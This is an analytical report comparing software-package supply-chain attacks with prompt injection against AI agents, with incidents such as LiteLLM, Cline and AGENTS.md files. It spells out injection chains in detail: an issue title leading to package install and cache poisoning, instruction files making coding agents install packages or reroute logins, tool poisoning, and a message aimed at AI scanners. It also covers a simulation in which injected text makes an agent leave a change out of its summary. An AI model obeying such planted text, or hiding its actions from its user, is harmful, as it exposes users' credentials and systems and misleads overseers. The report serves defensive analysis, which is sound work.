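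The victims are harder to count. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the packages ChainDrop infected normally have over two billion installs a month, but most of those installs would not have been of the malicious versions. After the AntV attack, researchers found more than 2,500 GitHub repositories that the worm had created to store stolen data. *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes a security company that treats this as a minimum number of victims. The true number could be higher, because the worm created repositories only as a fallback, but could also be lower, because the worm can use one stolen token to create several repositories.

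### LiteLLM, compromised twice

The best evidence of how many organisations one such attack can reach is the compromise of LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to AI models. In March 2026, attackers obtained a publishing token through a compromised security scanner called Trivy, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). They used it to publish versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. Researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the attack only because a bug in the malware crashed their system, according to Integrity360.

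PyPI blocked LiteLLM after 2 hours and 32 minutes. By then, the malicious versions of LiteLLM and another package, Telnyx, had a combined total of over 119,000 downloads, according to lilMONSTER, a business blog summarising PyPI's report. A security company later linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data from the LiteLLM attack to 2,488 corporate domains, roughly one for every 48 downloads. Downloads are therefore a poor measure of how many victims there were, though even 2,488 organisations is far more than anyone has confirmed for prompt injection.

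In October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that they used one engineer's GitHub account to change the release process, a second engineer's to approve the release and a third's to delete the records. Requiring a second person's approval didn't stop the attackers because they controlled both accounts. The malicious version was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. The attackers began testing some of the stolen keys about four and a half hours after the malware sent out the first of them.

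### Years of infiltration

Becoming a trusted maintainer is the route that takes the most effort. The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor spent over two years making genuine contributions to the project, a compression tool found on many Linux systems, before gaining maintainer access. The attacker then added code that would have given them access to any system running the compromised version. Someone discovered the backdoor in March 2024, before it reached most of the millions of systems at risk, and it has no known victims.

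| Route | Cost to the attacker | Potential reach | Time to discovery | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike name | An account and some plausible names | Usually small for each package | Can take years | No reliable total |
| Dependency confusion | Finding a company's internal package names | 35 organisations in Birsan's test | 5 days for PyTorch | $130,000 in rewards for Birsan |
| Stolen account or release system | From one phishing email to weeks of work | Packages with billions of downloads | Usually minutes or hours, once 3 days | From about $20 to data from 2,488 corporate domains |
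| Infiltration | Over two years | Millions of Linux systems | Before wide release | No known victims |

More effort doesn't guarantee the attacker a better result. The XZ Utils attacker worked for far longer than the people who compromised LiteLLM and apparently gained nothing, although a similar operation could have gone undetected.

### Comparing the two kinds of attack

| | Planted text | Malicious package |
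|---|---|---|
| Who can write it? | Anyone who can send an email, post a comment or publish a page | Anyone can publish a new package, but changing a popular one takes stolen or earned access |
| What triggers it? | An agent reads the text and obeys it | Someone installs the package or runs its code |
| Does it work every time? | No, and the rate varies greatly between models | Usually, if the code is allowed to run and has no serious bugs |
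| What access does it gain? | Whatever the agent's tools allow | Usually whatever the user or build server that runs it can access |
| How many victims can one effort reach? | Everyone whose agent reads the text, if the agent has suitable tools | Everyone who installs the bad version before its removal, and more if it spreads itself |
| How do people find it? | By checking what each agent read and did | Often by scanning a public registry |
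| How do people stop it? | The vendor changes the assistant, or someone deletes the text wherever it appears | The registry removes the package |
| What remains to repair? | Whatever the agent did or leaked | Stolen credentials, infected machines and anything built on them |

The biggest practical difference may be how people find the attack. A public registry gives everyone the same file, so one company's scanner can discover a malicious version and protect everybody else. A malicious email may be visible only to the recipient and her email provider, and the attacker can change the wording for each person. Successful package attacks are therefore much more likely to become public than successful injections, which also makes the historical comparison unfair.

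Removing a malicious package is quick, but repairing the damage often takes longer. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how the TanStack malware ran on the software company's build servers on 11 May. The company replaced the credentials it thought the attackers had stolen, but missed one. Three days later, the attackers used that credential to start copying the company's private code, and then demanded a ransom.

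Grafana refused to pay. It froze non-critical code changes, scanned 1,200 repositories and spent a week on security work across the engineering department. An outside firm finished investigating on 18 June and found no sign that the attackers had reached customers' production systems or altered Grafana's code. TanStack's maintainers had marked the malicious versions as unsafe within about an hour, but the clean-up at Grafana alone took more than five weeks.

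Stopping planted text can take longer. The vendor of an assistant can protect all its users at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, but that fix came roughly four months after researchers reported the flaw. People who run their own agents have to apply fixes themselves. The malicious text may also remain in mailboxes and shared documents, where another assistant could still read it.

### Expected victims, with invented numbers

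Two simple formulas make the difference in scale clearer:

package victims = installs × chance that the code runs

injection victims = reads × chance of obedience × share of agents with the needed tools

Suppose npm removes a malicious version of a popular package after 100,000 installs, and the code runs on 80% of the machines. If each install is on a separate machine, the attack has 80,000 victims. Now suppose another attacker sends 100,000 emails to people with AI assistants. Using the earlier odds for the employee's assistant, 90% of the emails pass the spam filter and the assistants read half of those, or 45,000. If 4% of those assistants obey and half of the ones that obey can send mail, the attack has 900 victims.

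The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Package victims | Injection victims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 900 |
| Models obey 0.5% of the time | 80,000 | About 110 |
| Every assistant obeys and can send mail | 80,000 | 45,000 |
| The attacker sends 10 million emails | 80,000 | 90,000 |
| 99% of installs are on machines that block the code | 800 | 900 |
| The package is obscure and has only 13 installs before its removal | About 10 | 900 |

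Even if every agent obeyed the emails, the ranking would stay the same, because the emails reach fewer machines than the package does. Sending more emails could reverse it, but ten million similar messages would probably trigger spam filters. If the share getting through fell from 90% to 9%, the number of victims would fall to 9,000.

The 13 installs are based on a real case. In October 2026, someone published a malicious version of a package for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the package averaged about 12,000 downloads a week and that researchers found the malicious version after 11 minutes. At a steady rate, 11 minutes would bring about 13 downloads. The malicious version would have had to stay up for roughly 16 hours to match the 900 victims of the emails.

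The formulas assume that the attacker already has access to the package, but getting that access may be the hardest part. Suppose three people spend 14 days trying to deceive a maintainer, or 42 days of work in total. They get about 1,900 victims per day of work if they always succeed, but an average of 190 if they succeed one time in ten. An attacker who needs three days to write and send the emails gets 300 per day of work, so at the lower success rate the email attack yields more.

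Neither formula measures how much the attacker gains from each victim. A build server may hold the keys to a company's cloud accounts, while an employee's mailbox may contain nothing the attacker wants. A huge number of installs can bring in almost nothing, as the qix attack showed.

### "Anyone can post text"

Injection is easier than hijacking a popular package because anyone can post text where an agent might read it. Writing to an employee takes minutes, while the axios attackers needed about two weeks and the XZ Utils attacker needed years.

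Publishing a new package is no harder than publishing a new web page, since anyone can do either. In both cases, the attacker's problem is that nobody has a reason to install the package or visit the page. Typosquatters respond by publishing packages under hundreds of names that resemble popular ones, and the scammers behind the fake Python library that charged agents $3 filled their page with search keywords.

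The argument is strongest when the attacker is targeting one particular person. He can send her an email or a calendar invitation, but he can't make her install a package. But if he wants to get into a particular company, dependency confusion may work just as well, because the company's own tools fetch the package.

### "Code runs reliably and text does not"

The opposite argument is that prompt injection is harder than a dependency attack, because a computer runs code exactly as written, whereas a model may ignore text. This is true once the malicious code is running. Hofer and colleagues' best attack on GPT-5 worked in 4.7% of runs, a success rate no attacker would accept from an install script.

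But malicious code has bugs too. Datadog found that the axios malware for Linux crashed inside containers, the isolated environments where many companies run their software. The malware bug that crashed FutureSearch's system exposed the first attack on LiteLLM.

The computer also has to allow the code to run. Gooding writes in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026) that almost every npm worm and credential stealer since late 2025 ran during installation. Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, no longer runs a dependency's install scripts unless the developer allows them. ChainDrop still relied on install scripts a month later, presumably because many developers had not upgraded or had allowed the scripts.

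Attackers can also have their code run when somebody uses the package, instead of during installation. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) describes a worm that did this as it spread through npm and PyPI in September 2026. In October, the malicious version of LiteLLM ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. Blocking install scripts therefore protects people who install a package without using it, but many others will run the malicious code soon after installing it.

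Waiting before installing new releases would stop more of these attacks. According to Robert, the package manager pnpm has refused releases less than 24 hours old by default since April 2026, and npm offers a similar delay but leaves it off by default. Most of the hijacked versions described here lasted only a few hours, so a one-day wait would have avoided them. It would not have helped with PyTorch, where the code went unnoticed for five days, or with packages like those in MALFEX. If everyone waited, attacks that scanners miss might take longer to find, since FutureSearch discovered the first LiteLLM attack by running the malware.

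Malicious code in a software package runs reliably, but it helps an attacker only once it is on the victim's machine. That reliability is a huge advantage in a popular package, because thousands of people will install the next version anyway. A new package with an unfamiliar name may be less useful to the attacker than a 4% chance of hijacking an assistant that reads every email it receives.

### When the attacker already controls the code

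A further argument is that injection adds nothing if the victim already runs the attacker's code. A package normally runs with the permissions of the person who installed it, and an agent on the same computer usually has the same permissions or fewer. The attacker's code can therefore read the same files and use the network itself, and persuading the agent to do so would only add a step that might fail.

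Recent attacks mostly fit this argument. ChainDrop collected passwords and cloud keys without an agent's help. The October version of LiteLLM also looked for login files for Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, so the attackers may have been able to use some victims' AI accounts without tricking the agents. In the Tensorlake case, the malicious package ran on developers' own machines, outside the isolated environments meant to contain agents, so it had more access than an agent inside one would.

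The argument also affects how to read injection benchmarks such as LivePI. A developer who imported the malicious packages in its repository cases by hand would have been exposed to the same attack as the agents. Those cases show that agents can run dangerous software, but not that agents are easy to control with text.

The argument fails when the agent can do something that the attacker's code can't. Suppose a coding agent tests an unfamiliar package in a container with no network connection and no passwords. The package's code runs, but it has nothing to steal and no way to send anything out. If the agent works outside the container and can publish changes to the company's software, instructions that the package writes into the test results could still persuade it to do so.

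Injection can also help an attacker who controls a package's description but can't get anyone to run its code, or who can comment on a project but can't change it. In these cases the attack again depends on whether the model obeys the injected text and what its tools allow.

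## Attacks that combine untrusted text with software packages

An attacker who publishes an unknown package needs somebody to install it, and one who can only post text needs an agent that can do damage. Combining text and packages can solve both problems. Planted text can get an agent to install a package or help an attacker take over a project's releases, and a package can carry instructions into an agent's prompt.

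### What happened to Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers had recently celebrated five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an AI assistant, running Claude Opus 4.5, to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that people filed on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the assistant could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection* (2026), described how a stranger could use this to take control of Cline's releases:

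1. The attacker files an issue with a title that asks the assistant to install a helper package. The title goes straight into the assistant's prompt.
2. The package's install script runs, which gives the attacker code on the machine that handles issues.
3. That code fills the project's cache, a store of files that its automated jobs share, with over 10 GB of junk. GitHub deletes the older entries to make room, and the attacker's code puts poisoned files in their place.
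4. The job that publishes Cline's nightly test version picks up those files, which steal its tokens for npm and two marketplaces for editor extensions. The same tokens can publish Cline's ordinary releases.

Khan tested the first two steps on a copy of the project. The model followed the instructions every time, although he doesn't say how many times he tried. He didn't try the later steps on Cline itself, but he had used the same cache-poisoning method on other projects.

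In Gray Swan's competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only 0.5% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that the issue title arrived in the assistant's own instructions rather than in a tool result. Installing a package is also an ordinary step for a coding agent. As with OpenClaw's group chats, much of the weakness was probably in the software around the model.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline, which acted only after he published his findings on 9 February. Cline then removed the assistant within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. But in *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) admits that the team deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

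The only change in that version was an install script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that its monitoring flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication. The version was downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it roughly eight hours later. According to Rizwan, nobody lost any data, and the editor extensions were never affected. Plate (2026), of Endor Labs, also rated the overall impact as low.

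The unauthorised release happened, but nobody has proved that it began with planted text. Khan found failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that suggested someone had poisoned the cache. The day after he published, he received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working tokens. He considers the issue assistant the most obvious way in, but says the attacker's route is unclear. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token.

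If the attacker did come in through an issue, a line of text replaced the kind of work that took the axios attackers two weeks, but only for the first step of the attack. The attackers who hit TanStack three months later also poisoned a cache, but they got their code in through a proposed change, without any AI agent. This method also works only where a project lets an agent run commands for strangers. Rizwan compares that to giving every GitHub user shell access, and says any future assistant of this kind will be read-only.

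### Skills and tool servers

Attackers can also use packages to give an agent instructions. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. An MCP server gives an agent new tools, along with descriptions that the model reads to learn how to use them. An attacker can hide instructions in those descriptions, which researchers call tool poisoning.

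*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the skill format does not separate data from instructions. A short description at the top of a skill enters the agent's prompt as soon as the user installs the skill, while the rest loads only when a request seems relevant. This makes the description more dangerous than the longer part, so a reviewer who only skims it is neglecting the greater risk.

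Between July and October 2026, the vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 components across npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, while 16% ran code during installation or import. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%.

These percentages cover only items that Ox, which sells security software, had already flagged as suspicious, so they don't mean that a quarter of all skills attack their users. Island, another vendor, looked at MCP servers in general and found signs of manipulative instructions or output in about 3.3% of them.

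Skills can still contain malicious code despite the 0%. Installing a package can run a script, but installing a skill normally just copies files, and any scripts in it run later, when the agent uses the skill. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills in public registries, lists scripts that steal credentials as one of the main kinds of attack.

That study and a scan by the vendor Snyk show how few suspicious skills turn out to be malicious.

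| Study | Skills examined | Suspicious | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub | 534 with critical issues (13.4%) | 76 (1.9%) |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 25,187 on skills.rest | 814 (3.2%) | 21 (0.08%) |

The two studies used different criteria, so the gap between 1.9% and 0.08% may not reflect a real difference between the registries. A few busy attackers could also account for much of the gap. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public collection for OpenClaw, and found that most came from a few large campaigns. The skills were built for purposes familiar from malicious packages, such as stealing credentials. Two were more unusual because they rewrote the agent's description of itself to make spreading to other agents part of its purpose.

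### The instruction file in a Downloads folder

AGENTS.md is a plain text file that developers put in a project's folder to tell coding agents how to work there. In October 2026, the vendor Forever Security described a malicious one in *Markdown Is the New Executable*. The vendor's software had stopped a customer's agent from installing function-color, an npm package from the MALFEX campaign. The instruction to install it was in an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The file was written for OpenAI's Codex and looked like ordinary engineering notes.

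Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever suspects a website, because a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click or permission. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer confirmed that a harmless demonstration of this worked.

When Forever then ran the attack, Codex installed and ran the package in more than 90% of attempts, whatever task the user gave it, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Most of those attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The file's length (13 KB) and dull tone seem to matter, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package. Codex also changed its settings for the whole computer, so the attacker's command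 would run in every later session.

Claude Code was harder to fool, and the attack on it required a different file but no malicious package. The file described a settings change as a switch to a company's internal gateway, and Claude Code made the change about half the time. Its requests then went to the researchers' server with the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account.

The file gave people a reason to install function-color, which obscure packages usually lack. But the attacker still needs a victim who visits his page and later opens an agent in Downloads, and Codex follows the file only if the user has worked in that folder before. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 people visit the page, 1 in 100 later meets those conditions, and the agent obeys 90% of the time, the attacker gets 90 victims.

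About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes, but those customers are companies, so the share of individual users is probably much lower. A vendor could make its agent ignore instruction files in Downloads, or ask the user before following one. Forever therefore seems too pessimistic when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because agents are supposed to obey these files.

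### When a package writes the instructions

A malicious package can also create the instruction file itself. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a simulation in which a malicious library detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summary.

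OpenAI concluded that this added no significant risk, since the attacker's code was already running. That is true of the delay, which the library could have added by editing the program's files. But the library had no other easy way to keep the change out of the summary Codex would write later. A developer who relied on that summary might approve the change, which would let it out of the isolated environment where Codex was working.

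Some real attackers also seem to find this useful. Phoenix Security's *The acceleration curve* names three malware campaigns from 2026 that gave coding agents hidden instructions, one through invisible characters and another through CLAUDE.md, the file that Claude Code reads.

### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model for code, note the names it invents, and register malicious packages under them. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

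Spracklen and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five newer models the same questions, nearly 40,000 of them, and checked every package name twice against the live registries. The share of nonexistent packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. It was 4.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five.

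Commercial models have therefore improved only slightly, and the gap between them and the best open models may have closed. Churilov's earlier estimates were about a quarter higher, partly because he had counted some package names in correct code as invented. Python code can load a package under a different name from the one used to install it.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov estimates that a search for invented names on the scale of his study would cost an attacker about $1,160. Yet few people seem to be exploiting these names. He had accidentally left an earlier list of invented names public for six months, and people registered only about 1% of them in that time, the same rate as for names he hadn't published.

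If 4% of recommendations name a package that doesn't exist, and people register 1% of those names, about one recommendation in 2,500 leads to a newly registered package. This assumes that models suggest the registered names about as often as the others. Many of those packages may be harmless, and an attack works only if the developer installs a harmful one.

Churilov did find some malware, though he identifies no victims. At least 23 of the names had hosted malicious packages that the registries had since removed, and somebody registered another of the names with malware after he ran his tests. The attackers didn't necessarily get the names from a model, since plausible names also attract ordinary typosquatters.

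An invented package name can spread if somebody copies it into a skill. The security company Aikido found that 237 code repositories contained skills telling agents to run react-codeshift, a package that didn't exist until an Aikido researcher registered it. After the first day, when automated scanners download almost any new package, it had 12 downloads in five days. Aikido attributes these to agents following the skills, which suggests that an attacker who registered the name would have had only a few victims.

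### Errors in a company's own instructions

An agent can also install a stranger's package without anyone planting text for it to read. Many companies publish a file called llms.txt that explains their products to AI agents. Researchers at Pandex checked 6,214 domains of large companies and defence contractors for these files. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that files on 120 of the domains referred to packages or web addresses that nobody owned. Possible reasons include human error, renamed packages and names that a model invented in the documentation.

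The researchers registered some of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when they ran. Within an hour, one package had run inside a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more reports followed. The agents that ran the packages included Claude, Codex and Hermes. In separate tests, the researchers asked agents to build something with a company's software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 30% of the time.

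Those agents were following genuine documentation, so training them to resist suspicious text might not have helped. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* reports that a file on clerk.com named an unregistered package, and that somebody registered that name and used it to distribute real malware. Clerk later fixed the file, but nobody knows whether the malware infected anyone.

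Models can also be wrong about packages that do exist. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes sessions in which coding agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. In 98% of those sessions, the agent seems to have remembered the server's name from its training data. One of these servers lets an agent use a browser, but it has a flaw that lets an attacker use planted text to run any command on the machine. A developer who installs it may think he has approved only web browsing. Glow Labs, which found the flaw, had not seen anyone exploit it.

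### Which package defences work on prose

Many skills, plugins and MCP servers come through npm and PyPI and have the same problems as other packages (Nesbitt, 2026). They can also use some of the same defences, though these vary in how well they handle written instructions. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* therefore exaggerates when it claims that these tools have none of the protections npm has gained since 2010.

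Pinning, which means always installing the same release, can stop later changes to text as well as code. Skills are usually static files that users update by hand, so they already resist silent changes, according to Noma Security research reported in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). An MCP server set to "latest" can change every time an agent loads it.

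Pinning is also easy to get wrong. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server at the security company Corelight that was pinned to one release but ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Its launcher fixed the server's version but not the versions of the packages it depended on. When Corelight froze both on five servers, none of the packages changed in 457 starts over two weeks, but someone then has to update the frozen code by hand.

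Pinning doesn't help if the text was malicious from the beginning, as it was in 82% of cases in Ox's study. Users also can't pin a server that runs on its publisher's own machines, as 67% of servers did. Each email or GitHub issue is new, so there is no earlier version to pin.

**Signatures.** A signature or certificate can show who published something and whether anyone has altered it since. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Plate's advice to watch for certificates that suddenly disappear, as happened with Cline's unauthorised release. But a certificate doesn't show that the contents are safe. TanStack's malicious packages had valid certificates, and the author of a malicious skill could sign it too. Ox could identify an owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, so users often don't know whose signature to expect.

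Scanners can detect malicious code more easily than malicious instructions. Code that collects passwords and sends them to an unknown server is suspicious almost anywhere, but an instruction to upload a file may be what the user wants, and an attacker can reword it endlessly. Attackers can also target scanners that use a language model to read the text. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package Uses Hidden Prompt and Script* (2025) describes a password-stealing package that contained a message to AI scanners saying the code was safe.

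Attackers can also keep the instructions out of the package. In *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief*, Ox reports an entry in the official MCP registry that pointed to a clean PyPI package, while the linked code repository held malicious settings files for coding agents. A scanner that checked only the package would have missed those files.

After npm removed function-color, agents could no longer install it by following the instruction files that named it, including copies nobody had found. Removing one package is much easier than finding all the text that refers to it, although the attacker can publish another under a new name. Registries also limit removals. npm lets an owner remove an established package only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, has one owner, and no public package depends on it. One of the abandoned MCP servers had 185,239 downloads in a week, far above that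 limit.

Attacks that use both text and a package give defenders an extra chance to stop them. Forever caught the AGENTS.md attack because it recognised the package, without judging the instructions. The attack on Claude Code included no package to recognise, only a change of settings that Claude Code normally asks a person to approve.
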